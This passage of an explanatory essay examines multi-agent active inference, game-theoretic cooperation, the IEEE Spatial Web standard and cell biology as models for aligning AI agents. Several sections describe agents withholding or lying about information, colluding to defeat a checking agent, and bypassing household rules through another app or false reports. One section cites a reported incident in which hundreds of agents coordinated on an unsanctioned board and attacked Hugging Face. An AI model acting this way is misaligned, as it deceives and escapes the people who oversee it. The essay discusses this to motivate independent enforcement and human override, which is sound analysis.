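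Active inference makes this claim tempting because an agent's goals are part of its model. Two agents with identical models also have identical prior preferences, C. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024) describes something similar in human groups, whose members align their expectations through dialogue and come to perceive the world and act in similar ways. ("Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word for anticipating what is about to happen.)

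Agents that share beliefs normally exchange probabilities over hidden states. These messages change what the receiver thinks is true, but not its preferences (C). Leventov plays down this difference by treating goals as predicted states within a plan, which the agent can abandon at any step. That fairly describes intermediate steps, such as fetching a bin bag, but in the standard scheme C stays the same when the agent switches plans.

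### Two robots and one charger

Suppose two desk-clearing robots are about to run out of power and there is time for only one to use the office's single charger. They agree on where the charger is, how much power each has left and what will happen to the one that misses out. They also have the same C, which gives a probability of 0.9 to "I am charged" and 0.1 to "I am flat". The expected free energy (G) is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, for getting the charger and ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, for missing out. Each robot would therefore lower its G by 2.20 nats by taking the charger from the other, and learning more facts about the world would not change that.

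The conflict comes from the word "I", which refers to a different robot in each copy of the model. If C instead gave 0.9 to "robot 1 is charged", both robots would want robot 1 charged, and robot 2 would let its own battery run down. Copying a preference for clear desks would also give them a common goal, because both would want the charger to go to whichever robot could clear more desks. Designers can therefore give agents a common goal by copying C, but only if C does not refer to the agent that holds it. A preference for one's own continued operation, which Friston and colleagues recommend in their white paper, does not meet this condition.

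Sharing beliefs can even start the conflict. If only robot 1 knows where the charger is, it can charge without competition until it tells robot 2. A robot that foresees this has a reason to withhold the location or lie about it.

Agents can share beliefs and still have opposing goals in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two chess players may agree entirely about the rules, the position and who is winning, yet they want opposite results. A reader raised this objection with Leventov, using the example of an agent and its clone in a place with resources for only one of them. A reply, apparently by Leventov, accepted the point as "a valid caveat".

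Leventov could answer that his shared methodology includes ethics. Two robots with the same impartial principle, such as giving the charger to whichever has the more urgent job, would agree about which should have it. But that agreement would come from shared values, which the robots would not get from sharing facts and science.

He argues more convincingly for the converse, that agents with different models can't reliably share a goal even if they use the same words for it. If users ask an AI to make people happy, for example, the result depends on what it takes happiness to be, how it judges whether people are happy, and whether it accepts making some of them unhappy along the way. An AI that differs from its users on these points could pursue "happiness" faithfully and produce something they never wanted.

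### Understanding a partner's goals

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) tested whether agents do better as a group when they can understand each other, share goals, or both. They simulated two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent sought food and had two equally attractive targets, one shared with its partner and one private. The agents had to work out where they were on the ring from a chemical sensor, which was very good in the strong agent and almost useless in the weak one.

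In some simulations, the weak agent also had theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes or intends. It already knew which targets its partner wanted, and it used the partner's movements to work out its own position. The researchers aligned the agents' goals in some simulations with theory of mind and in some without it, and they ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

| Theory of mind | Goal alignment | Result |
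|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agents pursued shared and private targets about equally often |
| Yes | No | The weak agent settled faster, with no apparent improvement in collective performance |
| No | Yes | Collective performance improved, but the weak agent was slower than with theory of mind alone |
| Yes | Yes | The weak agent and the collective both did well |

An agent that knew its partner's desires used that knowledge to pursue its own. The agents converged on the shared target only when Kaufmann and colleagues aligned the agents' goals by setting an alignment parameter to 1. This removed the private target from each agent's preferences and made each agent assume that its partner no longer had one either. They acknowledge that this step "may seem quite artificial".

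Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that alignment "emerges endogenously" from the interaction of the agents. The simulations show that agents with a common target can coordinate without further instructions, but they don't show where a common target would come from. The measure of collective performance also favours alignment, because it treats the shared target as the group's goal. An agent that reached its private target counted against the group, even though it had achieved its own goal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that selection or learning could set the degree of alignment in a later model.

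### Free-energy equilibrium

When agents keep their separate goals, the outcome depends on how each responds to the others. Game theorists usually analyse this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to agents that minimise a free energy, which measures how far an agent's beliefs about the future are from its preferences. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its free energy by changing only its own behaviour. The framework also covers agents that are only partly rational or have mistaken models of the world.

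One round of the prisoner's dilemma shows how the two kinds of equilibrium are related. The points are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Let agent i's preferred probability for each pair of moves be proportional to e^(γuᵢ), where uᵢ is its points and γ is a precision that sets how strongly it cares about them. Its free energy is then

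Fᵢ = KL[π₁(a₁) π₂(a₂) ‖ Cᵢ(a₁, a₂)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities with which the two agents choose their moves, a₁ and a₂. Agent i can change only its own π, and it minimises Fᵢ by choosing each move with a probability proportional to e^(γ × expected points). Defecting is worth 1 + p points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates with probability p. When both agents respond in this way, the equilibrium is the p that satisfies

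p = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(1 + p)))

Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. As γ grows, the agents make fewer mistakes and p falls toward zero. In the limit, they respond perfectly to the points and both defect, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

Hyland and colleagues compare free-energy equilibria with what agents would do if they minimised their joint free energy. The table shows this comparison for the prisoner's dilemma, using the minimum of the sum F₁ + F₂.

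| Precision γ | Cooperation when each minimises its own free energy | Average points each | Cooperation when they minimise the total | Average points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 | 69% | 2.60 |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.05 | 91% | 2.91 |
| No limit | 0% | 1 | 100% | 3 |

An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone in it. Both agents would prefer to cooperate with each other, but neither can bring that about by changing only its own behaviour. Making the agents more precise lowers each one's equilibrium score from 1.63 points to 1, because less precise agents sometimes cooperate by mistake. False beliefs can also lead to a bad equilibrium. If both robots wrongly believe the charger is broken, neither tries it, both run out of power, and neither expects to gain by acting differently.

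Lowering the total free energy is not always an improvement either. If one of the two robots is certain to get the charger, their scores add up to 2.41 nats. If they toss a coin for it, each robot's score is 0.51 and the total falls to 1.02. The toss still charges only one robot. The total falls only because each robot's G is reduced by the information it gains from learning who won.

Hyland and colleagues also extend ideas from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested choices lead to good outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma with a precision of 4, fining defectors 3 points raises cooperation at equilibrium from 1.7% to 98%, although neither agent cares any more about the other. This requires an outsider who can detect defection and collect the fine, which is harder when the agents are more capable than the outsider.

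### Cooperation in repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly may cooperate without a fine, because each agent's move can affect the other's later moves. Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023), in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that two identical active inference agents can learn to cooperate even though each would most like to exploit the other. Each agent's C assigned log preferences of 4 to defecting against a cooperator, 3 to mutual cooperation, 2 to mutual defection and 1 to cooperating with a defector. The agents saw both moves after each round and learned the transition array B, which here predicts the next pair of moves from the last pair and the agent's own choice. They always took the action with the lower G.

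At first, each agent assigned equal probability to its partner cooperating or defecting. Defecting then had an average expected payoff of 3 and cooperating 2, so both defected. Each round of mutual defection lowered each agent's estimate of the chance that its partner would cooperate the next time the agent defected. Once that estimate fell below about 14%, the agents tried cooperating.

Preferences alone would never have made them switch to cooperating, because defecting was worth at least 2 to them and cooperating, which they had not tried, was worth an average of exactly 2. But the risk term also favours outcomes that the agent can't predict, as it did in the grid world of Torresan and colleagues. This added 0.69 nats to the appeal of cooperating, while defecting became less appealing as its result became more certain.

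The agents had now seen mutual cooperation, but not what happens when one of them defects after it. Both tried defecting in the same round, which returned them to mutual defection. They alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until they learned that defecting after cooperation would bring defection in return, and from then on they cooperated in every round. Learning this took about one and a half times as many rounds as they had played before first cooperating.

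The agents had learned a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The strategy worked because the agents were exact copies and always made the same move. Each therefore learned that its partner would match whatever it did, which isn't true of partners in general. When Demekas and colleagues stopped one trained agent from learning and paired it with a partner that moved at random, the agent, which still preferred exploiting its partner to cooperating, defected after every round in which their moves had differed.

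Agents that learned at different speeds often failed to cooperate. The faster learner tried cooperating while the slower one was still defecting, which discouraged the faster agent and rewarded the slower one for defecting. Unless both happened to try cooperation in the same round, they stayed in mutual defection. Similar learning rates generally helped, though the pattern was irregular. Adding some randomness to the agents' choices let more pairs escape mutual defection, because an accidental move could reveal the benefit of cooperating.

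Planning ahead makes an agent more sensitive to how its partner will react, which helps only if the partner rewards cooperation. In simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, an agent whose concern for its partner, λ, was 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round and 95% of the time when it planned two rounds ahead, because it could then foresee that its partner would return cooperation. Its average score rose from 2.37 to 2.93 points. Between two agents with a λ of 0.4, however, mutual cooperation fell from 53% to 46% when one of them planned three rounds ahead. Neither agent responded much to the other's last move, so cooperating in one round did little to encourage cooperation later.

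Agents that want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, studied repeated games with more than one Nash equilibrium and found that agents do not necessarily minimise the expected free energy of the group. One such game is the stag hunt. Suppose two robots can lift a heavy box together for 4 points each, or carry a small parcel alone for 3. A robot that tries to lift the box alone gets nothing, so each should lift only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the other will. If both think the chance is lower, both carry parcels, even though they agree that lifting the box together would be better.

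Sharing beliefs would solve this problem. A robot that intends to lift has good reason to say so, its partner has good reason to believe it, and both then lift. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is weak evidence that an agent will cooperate, because an agent that plans to defect also wants its partner to expect cooperation. Whether communication produces cooperation therefore depends on how far the agents' goals already agree.

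### When the agents agree and people don't

Cooperation between agents isn't always good for people. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by refusing to give evidence against each other, but the prosecutor wants them to defect. A company that uses one AI agent to check another's work is in the prosecutor's position, since the check fails if the agents protect each other. Two desk-clearing robots that both prefer empty desks would have no conflict with each other. They could honestly share which owners were on holiday, divide up the desks and clear them faster than either could alone, throwing away papers the owners wanted. Minimising the robots' joint free energy would not protect the owners, because the total doesn't include the owners' free energy.

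The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not active inference agents, but they worked together on something the people responsible for them had not approved.

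## Ecosystems of intelligence and the Spatial Web standard

In their 2022 white paper, Friston and colleagues propose that advanced AI should be a network of people and specialised agents instead of one very large system. AI companies have made much of their progress by adding data and parameters to single neural networks. The proposed network would connect many smaller agents that know their own surroundings well, and let them pass tasks to whichever agent does them best. Friston and colleagues expect higher forms of intelligence to emerge from these connections.

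The white paper supports its case for networks of agents with examples from nature. Colonies of slime moulds can navigate surfaces and solve difficult mathematical problems, and a school of fish can sense changes in light over a much wider area than any one fish can. These examples show that groups can do things their members can't, but not that a network of separate agents would outperform a single large system, because a neural network is also a collection of simple units working together. Choosing between the two designs requires comparing them on the same tasks, which the white paper does not do.

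Friston and colleagues point out that a network of this kind faces a practical obstacle, because most AI systems learn their own way of dividing up the world and can't easily pass on what they know. The systems have no common high-level language apart from human languages, so the researchers want developers to build one and to design agents that share knowledge well.

### Stages and deadlines

The white paper ends with a timetable for building the network in stages. S0 is existing deep learning and reinforcement learning, and S4 is a network that combines human and artificial intelligence. The timetable has no starting date, so the table below counts from both the paper's first version (December 2022) and its revision (January 2024).

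| Stage | What the agents do | Time allowed | Due, from first version | Due, from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, sentient | Form beliefs, pursue preferences and seek information | 6 months | June 2023 | July 2024 |
| S2, sophisticated | Plan by predicting what they will know after acting | 1 year | December 2023 | January 2025 |
| S3, sympathetic | Infer the attitudes of users, other agents and themselves | 2 years | December 2024 | January 2026 |
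| S4, shared | Form a collective intelligence with people and one another | 8 years | December 2030 | January 2032 |

"Sentient" here means only that an agent responds to what it senses, and the paper explicitly doesn't claim that such agents are conscious.

The first three deadlines have passed on either count. Whether researchers met them depends on how literally one reads the definitions. The desk-clearing robot fits S2, because it chooses to ask its owner by predicting what it will know afterwards and how it will use the answer. The agents that Pitliya and colleagues placed on a nine-square grid did some of what S3 requires when they predicted each other's moves. But Friston and colleagues also say that S2 corresponds to what people usually call artificial general intelligence, and a robot with four small arrays is far from that. The stages describe methods of reasoning, which even a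 very limited agent can use.

The white paper rates the theory behind all four stages as established, along with software demonstrations of S1 and S2. It rates deployment at scale as "provisional" for S1 to S3 and "aspirational" for S4. VERSES, the company behind the white paper, has since stopped working on AI. In February 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, who both co-wrote the white paper, had resigned for personal reasons. Their interim successor said the company would concentrate on turning its research into commercial products.

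Four months later, VERSES AI announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations and accepted the resignation of Friston, its chief science officer (VERSES AI, 2026). By July, it had also lost its interim chief executive and its chief financial officer, and could give no assurance that it would continue operating (VERSES AI, 2026). A company can fail for reasons unrelated to its science, so this doesn't refute the programme. But S4 has four to five years left on the timetable, and the company that sponsored it is no longer doing the research.

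### Diversity, bias and power

In the white paper's ethics section, Friston and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of sympathy, meaning that agents share parts of their generative models and can take one another's perspective. They want agents to understand the world similarly enough to coordinate, but without becoming uniform or relating to one another like predator and prey.

They reject the ant colony as a model because its members are mostly interchangeable. Each person has had different experiences and so knows something nobody else does. They conclude that the network must protect people's individuality "for architectural reasons" as well as moral ones, since identical members would have less to share.

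The architectural reason protects people only while they have information the network lacks. Suppose an agent is trying to determine whether an office is occupied. Once sensors have made it 99% sure, a report from someone inside adds almost no information. If the agent chose its sources by expected information gain, as the white paper suggests, it would then ignore that person in favour of almost any other source. A separate rule would have to give people a right to be heard.

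The paper also predicts that belief sharing will limit eccentricity, because unusual beliefs can't by definition be the norm. But limiting unusual beliefs doesn't stop most of a network from sharing a false one. The echo chambers that Çatal and colleagues simulated formed around such shared false beliefs.

The white paper suggests giving the network extra layers that monitor the whole and direct its attention, much as a brain does. Whoever controlled those layers could influence which messages every agent below them received. The paper acknowledges this and says that any design has to allow for people's vulnerability and counterbalance abuses of power, but it proposes no mechanism for doing so.

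Explicit models may help auditors find bias, but the paper acknowledges that agents that learn from discriminatory data will still discriminate, and that the harm grows when companies deploy them at industrial scale. It says these concerns "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means" and will probably require new social policies, regulation and ethical norms. The paper still presents shared intelligence as a responsible path to advanced AI.

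### The three parts of the standard

As a first step towards the network, the white paper calls for a common language and a protocol for sending messages. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, already had a working group on this. Its standard for the Spatial Web, IEEE 2874-2025, received board approval on 28 May 2025. According to IEEE (2025), it has the same content as a document that the Spatial Web Foundation supplied.

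The standard is a reference model that lists the parts a Spatial Web system needs and specifies what each must do. IEEE describes it as setting requirements for more detailed specifications "to be developed". The working group's slides on the draft, IEEE's *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance*, explain the three main parts.

- The Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML) describes things, places, people, agents and what agents may do. Its basic unit is the domain, an entity that keeps its identity over time and can have rights and credentials. A room, a company and a robot can each be a domain.
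- The Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP) carries messages between the computers on the network. A message describes an activity in HSML and the change it is meant to bring about.
- The Universal Domain Graph (UDG) is a distributed record of how all known domains are related, such as which room a device is in and which organisation the room belongs to.

Every domain can have an authority, which sets the rules for what happens there. An agent presents credentials to prove that it meets those rules, and a contract ties a general activity to a particular agent, place and time. *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*, a talk about HSML, contrasts this with most current systems, where programmers write such rules into application code. Putting the rules in the graph would let auditors read them without reading the code, just as they can read the desk-clearing robot's preferences from C.

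### A request to a home battery

Suppose a household lets an AI agent manage its heating and a 10 kWh battery. The household requires the rooms to stay between 22 and 25 °C and the battery to stay at least 50% full during the evening peak. At six o'clock the battery is 80% full, electricity prices are high, and the agent wants to sell 4 kWh to the grid. Under the scheme in the slides, the request could proceed as follows:

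1. The agent searches the UDG to find the battery, the home it belongs to and the authority for that home, which is the household.
2. It describes the sale in HSML, including the credentials that the sale requires and the expected result, a battery that is 40% full.
3. It sends the description over HSTP, with an identifier that shows who is asking.
4. Software acting for the household compares the request with its rules. The sale would leave the battery below 50%, so the software can refuse it, which the slides call filtering. It can also offer a smaller sale of 3 kWh, which they call modulation.
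5. If the agent accepts, a contract records the amount, the time and the parties, and the battery releases the power.

The electricity network may have its own rules about sales, and the request has to satisfy those too. The slides say the system must be able to represent conflicts between rules at different levels, but that doesn't resolve them. For example, if the network operator orders every home battery to discharge to 30% in an emergency, somebody still has to decide whether the order outranks the household's rule.

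Uncertain results make the check harder. Suppose the agent also asks to switch off the heating for an hour and predicts that the rooms will cool to 22.4 °C. If its forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, there is a 16% chance that they will fall below 22. The household's rule doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the software could approve the request based on the average and the family could still be cold. The white paper proposes that agents exchange whole probability distributions, which would let the software calculate this risk, but an HSTP message that only requests a change doesn't have to include one.

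### Agents that break the rules

VERSES AI's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* presents the language and protocol as a way to govern intelligent agents, because they define how agents may interact with digital and physical systems. In the home example, an agent that follows the protocol learns what it may do before it acts, and the household has a record of the agent's requests. This could prevent many mistakes by well-behaved agents from different companies.

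It offers much less protection against an agent that doesn't comply. According to the slides, safety comes partly from agents regulating themselves and partly from rules, contracts and credentials that the agents can reason about. Neither physically stops an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without its permission. Similarly, if the battery also has a manufacturer's app and the agent has the password, the agent can sell the 4 kWh through the app, and the household's software never receives a request that it could refuse.

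An agent can also lie while following the protocol. If it falsely reports that the battery is 95% full, a sale of 4 kWh appears to leave 55%, and the software approves it. The agent's digital signature identifies who sent the figure but doesn't verify that it is true.

Two agents can together break the rule even if both are honest. Suppose each asks to sell 3 kWh, and the software checks both requests against the same battery reading of 80%. Each sale alone would leave the battery at 50%, so both requests pass, but together they leave it at 20%. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the first agent's 3 kWh before it checks the second request.

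A banned agent could return under a new identifier. The Spatial Web Foundation's draft specification for identifiers, *SWIDs and SWID Documents* (2025), lets an entity create one without involving any particular authority, and registering it is optional. The household can demand a credential showing membership of a trusted group, which a new identifier wouldn't have. But the sample credential in the specification is valid for more than nine years, and an agent could become unsafe in that time, so the group would need a quick way to cancel the credential.

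Something the agent doesn't control has to enforce the rules. The battery's controller could measure the battery's charge itself, ignore any command the household hasn't approved and stop discharging at 50%. It would then block the false report, the double sale and the manufacturer's app. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, has published a manifesto that calls for this kind of separation between an agent's reasoning and the execution of its actions, and for an emergency stop and human override (EIN Presswire, *Digital Twin Consortium Publishes Industrial AI Agent Manifesto, Led by XMPro*). Carey proposes a small, verifiable shutdown module for the same reason.

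This kind of controller would work with any agent and any protocol. The standard could supply the approval that the controller checks, but most of the safety would come from the controller. The controller would protect only the battery, so if the agent could raise the household's electricity bill through another device, that device would need its own limit.

### Active inference is optional

The slides define an agent as a domain that senses its environment, maintains a model of it and acts to achieve goals. The desk-clearing robot fits this definition, but a reinforcement learning agent with a world model could too, as could a language model with access to sensors and tools. None of them would have to minimise free energy to fit it. Active inference agents don't need the Spatial Web either, and the simulated sentinels that shared beliefs did so without it.

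The white paper did influence how the working group planned to classify agents. The slides describe five levels of intelligence, L0 to L4, which resemble S0 to S4 and reuse most of their names. At the bottom of the scale, however, the white paper's S0 includes all of today's deep learning, while L0 covers simple reflexes without memory or learning. A language-model agent that learns, adapts to context and makes long-term plans would match the description of L2. The levels therefore rank agents by what they can do, whether or not they use active inference.

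This matters for the safety claims because a network that admits every kind of agent can't rely on the properties of one kind. Even if active inference made agents cautious, this definition wouldn't ensure that the next agent to request power from the battery was cautious too.

### Control of the standard

Work on the standard began in 2020, when IEEE designated it a "public imperative", a label that VERSES AI says IEEE usually reserves for humanitarian projects. IEEE's working group later voted on the text, which gave members from outside VERSES a say in the standard. VERSES AI reported that some members voted against approval, so the group had to address their comments before publication.

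VERSES was nevertheless closely involved in every stage. René chaired the working group while he was chief executive of VERSES. The slides list seventeen people on the Spatial Web Foundation's writing team, nine of whom also co-wrote the white paper. The company built the standard into its own product, Genius, and told developers that this would give them an immediate advantage in building systems that work together. If the standard had been widely adopted, VERSES would have had an early lead in selling software for it.

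Companies often write standards for technology they sell. These standards can still be good, but the company's claims about governance come from an interested party. Participants in *IEEE P2874 Spatial web 3.0*, a developers' forum thread, noticed a smaller tension between the foundation's statement that no company owns the Spatial Web and its claim to the name as a trademark.

The collapse of VERSES removes much of the commercial interest but also a large source of labour. The foundation and IEEE can continue without the company, but they will need other organisations to write the missing specifications and build software that follows them.

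### Adoption by late 2026

There is little public evidence that the standard is being used. In late 2025, IEEE listed no active projects for the working group, and its calendar for the group had no upcoming events in February 2026. The Spatial Web Foundation has continued some of the work itself, but its *Spatial Web Identifiers (SWIDs) and SWID Documents Implementation Specification*, dated 26 September 2025, is only at version 0.1.

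The best-known reported user is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to the summary of an October 2025 presentation, *spatial web to the open geospatial consortium*, the laboratory used the Spatial Web for digital twins (computer models of physical systems) across different platforms. The foundation supported the presentation, and the summary doesn't include the project's size or whether it continued. Companies may also use the standard privately, but a shared network needs many participants who can find each other.

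Developers have meanwhile adopted other protocols for connecting agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass tasks to one another. Both had free specifications that programmers could implement immediately. IEEE 2874 is broader, since it includes a general map of places, authorities and rules that MCP and A2A lack, but this also makes it harder to start using. For example, a programmer who wants an agent to read a calendar needs a way to call the calendar but doesn't need a graph of everything in the building.

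MCP and A2A have the same weakness as the Spatial Web standard against agents that don't comply. A server can refuse a request that comes through the protocol, but it can't stop an agent from reaching the same device by another route. The Spatial Web standard has failed to spread, but wider adoption would not have solved this problem.

Other organisations are now working on the physical and spatial uses that were supposed to distinguish the Spatial Web standard. Daws (2026), in *Anthropic standard lets AI agents run lab and factory hardware*, reports that Anthropic has opened a research preview of a Model Hardware Standard. The Metaverse Standards Forum (2026) is linking three-dimensional online worlds using existing standards from several bodies, including the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C also wants a larger role. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*,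 argues that it should be where AI developers and the rest of the web agree on standards for agents, and notes that every major AI platform now includes a browser that an agent can operate.

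## Cells and bodies as a model for aligning groups of agents

Trillions of cells build and repair a human body without a written protocol or a central controller directing each one. Some researchers in active inference take this as evidence that separate agents can come to serve one goal, and they look to cells for ways to align AI agents with each other and with people.

In this theory, a body is an agent made of smaller agents, because one Markov blanket can sit inside another. A liver cell's blanket is its membrane, the liver's is its outer surface, and the body's is its skin and sense organs. The theory can describe each as minimising free energy at its own scale. A cell's surroundings are largely other cells, so the signals it releases are part of what its neighbours have to infer. *Multiscale integration* (2019) adds up the free energies at all these scales into one total for the whole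 system.

That total can fall while one part does worse. If three cells each have a free energy of 2 nats and a change moves them to 1, 1 and 3, the total drops from 6 to 5 even though the third cell is worse off. Real bodies also sacrifice some of their parts. When an embryo forms a hand, for example, the cells between the future fingers die.

### Eight cells that find their places

In *Knowing one's place* (2015), Friston, Levin and colleagues simulated how identical cells could assemble themselves into a simple creature with a head, a body and a tail. Eight cells started at the same spot with the same generative model, which listed the eight places in the finished creature, the chemical signals a cell should release in each place, and the signals it should sense there. No cell started with information about which place was its own.

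A cell can work out its place from its neighbours' signals only if they are already in their places and releasing the right signals. The simulated cells got around this by starting with guesses. Each cell assigned a probability qₖ to being in place k, and predicted a mixture of the signals gₖ that belong to the different places:

predicted signals = Σ qₖ gₖ

The cell then released signals that matched this prediction and moved towards concentrations that matched it. Suppose there are only two cells and two places, head and tail, and one cell's estimated probability of being the head happens to start at 51%. It releases slightly more head signal than tail signal. In the finished creature, only the tail is next to the head, so this signal raises the second cell's estimated probability of being the tail, and the second cell releases more tail signal. That raises the first cell's estimated probability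 of being the head. The small random difference grows until the cells settle in different places.

In the simulation with eight cells, the cells spread out quickly and began to take on their final types at about the eighth of 32 time steps. The sum of their free energies rose at first, because they dispersed too fast, and then fell sharply. When the researchers stopped the simulation, the creature had roughly the right shape, though some cells still confused the head with the body or the body with the tail. In another run, the researchers cut the creature in two after eight steps and duplicated the cells in each half. Each half developed into a complete creature, although the half made of future head cells took longer.

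AI agents that worked this way could recover from losses without a central controller. Eight desk-clearing robots with a shared plan of the office could each infer from the others' reports which area to cover. If one broke down, the rest could notice the gap and rearrange themselves.

A shared plan isn't enough if the agents misread each other. Friston and colleagues changed the cells' sensitivity to signals without changing their models. Suppressing the background chemical gradients they used to find their positions left the cells uncertain of their identities. Doubling the cells' sensitivity to their own internal signals stopped them from migrating and specialising, and weakening their response to the head signal shrank the head.

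The simulated cells also had no conflicting goals. Their models all specified the same finished form, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and no cell preferred a place in the head to one in the tail. The cells could not divide, so none could multiply at the others' expense as a cancer cell does. *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* (2022) reused the eight-cell design and again left out cell division. Friston and colleagues left open whether their results extend to societies.

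### Why cells stop cooperating

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and a co-author of *Knowing one's place*, has developed a theory of why real cells cooperate and why they sometimes stop. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines a self by the goals it can pursue. Its boundary, which Levin calls a cognitive light cone, is set by the most distant events in space and time that it can measure and try to affect. A tick's light cone covers little more than its immediate surroundings. A dog's is larger, but doesn't include events several miles away in two weeks' time. People can work towards things that will happen after their deaths.

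Levin argues that cells enlarge their light cones by connecting to each other. Many connect through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. Connected cells can respond to events far from any one of them and pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as a limb of the right length. For example, when researchers put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong positions, the organs move along unusual paths until the animal has a largely normal frog face.

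In this theory, cancer begins when a cell's light cone shrinks. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as its environment, so it multiplies and moves to wherever conditions suit it. Levin stresses that such a cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, which also serves itself but as part of a larger self.

The experiments behind this theory mostly use tadpoles and change the voltage across cells' membranes. Cancer cells tend to be depolarised, meaning this voltage is closer to zero. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* (2022) gives −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 for breast cancer cells from patients. Levin reports that depolarising one group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles made pigment cells spread like a cancer. *Xenopus Models of Cancer* (2018) says the depolarised cells had this effect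 on pigment cells around them. In any one animal, either all the pigment cells changed or none did.

Making the voltage across cell membranes more negative can suppress tumours. Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, gave frog embryos a cancer-causing human gene along with light-activated proteins that make the voltage more negative. Exposing the embryos to light for 24 hours reduced the number with tumour-like growths by 31% or 32%, depending on the protein. When the researchers waited until growths had formed before using the light, it increased by 31% the number of animals whose growths returned to normal. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, had already reduced tumours by changing the voltage of cells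 far from them.

Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) tested cell connections more directly in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* and found that blocking gap junctions produced fewer tumours. This complicates the theory that isolation leads to cancer, under which blocking them should produce more. Blocking them on the tumour's side of the embryo lowered tumour incidence by 6.6%, and blocking them on the opposite side lowered it by 15.8%. Adding more permeable gap junctions on the opposite side or throughout the embryo raised incidence by 6.4% to 11.4%.

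Other evidence supports the original prediction. Chernet, Fields and Levin cite mice that lack one gap junction protein and develop liver tumours 25 times as often as usual. They also note that most human tumour cells make less gap junction protein. Connections between cells therefore seem to suppress some tumours and promote others, perhaps because gap junctions can carry both harmful and helpful signals.

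None of these experiments shows that the size of a cell's self is what matters. Chernet, Fields and Levin attribute the effect of distant cells' voltage to butyrate, a small molecule that influences cells through their gene-regulating enzymes, and this explanation doesn't require cells to have selves. Levin thinks descriptions of cells as having selves should be judged by whether they lead to useful experiments, and his own suggests trying to reconnect cancer cells to the surrounding tissue instead of killing them.

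### Caring about the whole

The lesson for AI would be to connect agents so that each one's model includes the goals of the group. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, including Levin, 2022) uses gap junctions to show how this could work. When an injury causes a burst of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads through these junctions to neighbouring cells. Nothing marks where the calcium came from, so a cell can't distinguish its neighbour's injury from its own and responds to both. It also can't keep information from the cells around it, or harm them without being affected itself within seconds.

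Doctor and colleagues expect good rules for coupling to help with designing AI as well as with building societies. But AI agents that share beliefs need each piece of evidence to carry a label showing which agent it came from, so that they can remove evidence from an agent that lies. Calcium signals between cells carry no such label. Agents connected as closely as these cells would also lose their separate Markov blankets, so they would be aligned only in the sense that they had merged.

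Doctor and colleagues also argue that an agent becomes more intelligent as it cares about more. They define stress as the gap between current and optimal conditions, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and find ways to relieve it. An agent that responds to others' stress as well as its own has more problems to notice and solve. Their ideal is the bodhisattva of Mahayana Buddhism, who vows to awaken for the benefit of all sentient beings and so has an unlimited range of concern.

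But an agent can care about something without being able to act on it. Doctor and colleagues give the example of a chess player aiming for a checkmate that requires pieces the player has already lost. A designer could give the desk-clearing robot a preference for everyone on Earth to be pleased without making the robot any better at telling rubbish from contracts. A wide range of concern may motivate an agent to learn, but the agent still needs a way to learn.

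An agent can also be concerned with everyone and wish them harm, so for safety, what it wants for others matters more than how many others it considers. Doctor and colleagues discuss Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants to prevent every being from awakening. They argue that Māra needs less intelligence than a bodhisattva because he only wants things to stay as they are. But keeping things as they are can be hard work. An agent that wanted every desk in a city to stay cluttered would have to watch all the desks and stop anyone from cleaning them.

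### Which conditions carry over

Cells cooperate under conditions that may not hold for AI agents or people. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and have almost identical genes. Biologists explain why this matters with Hamilton's rule, which says that natural selection favours a costly act when

r × B > C

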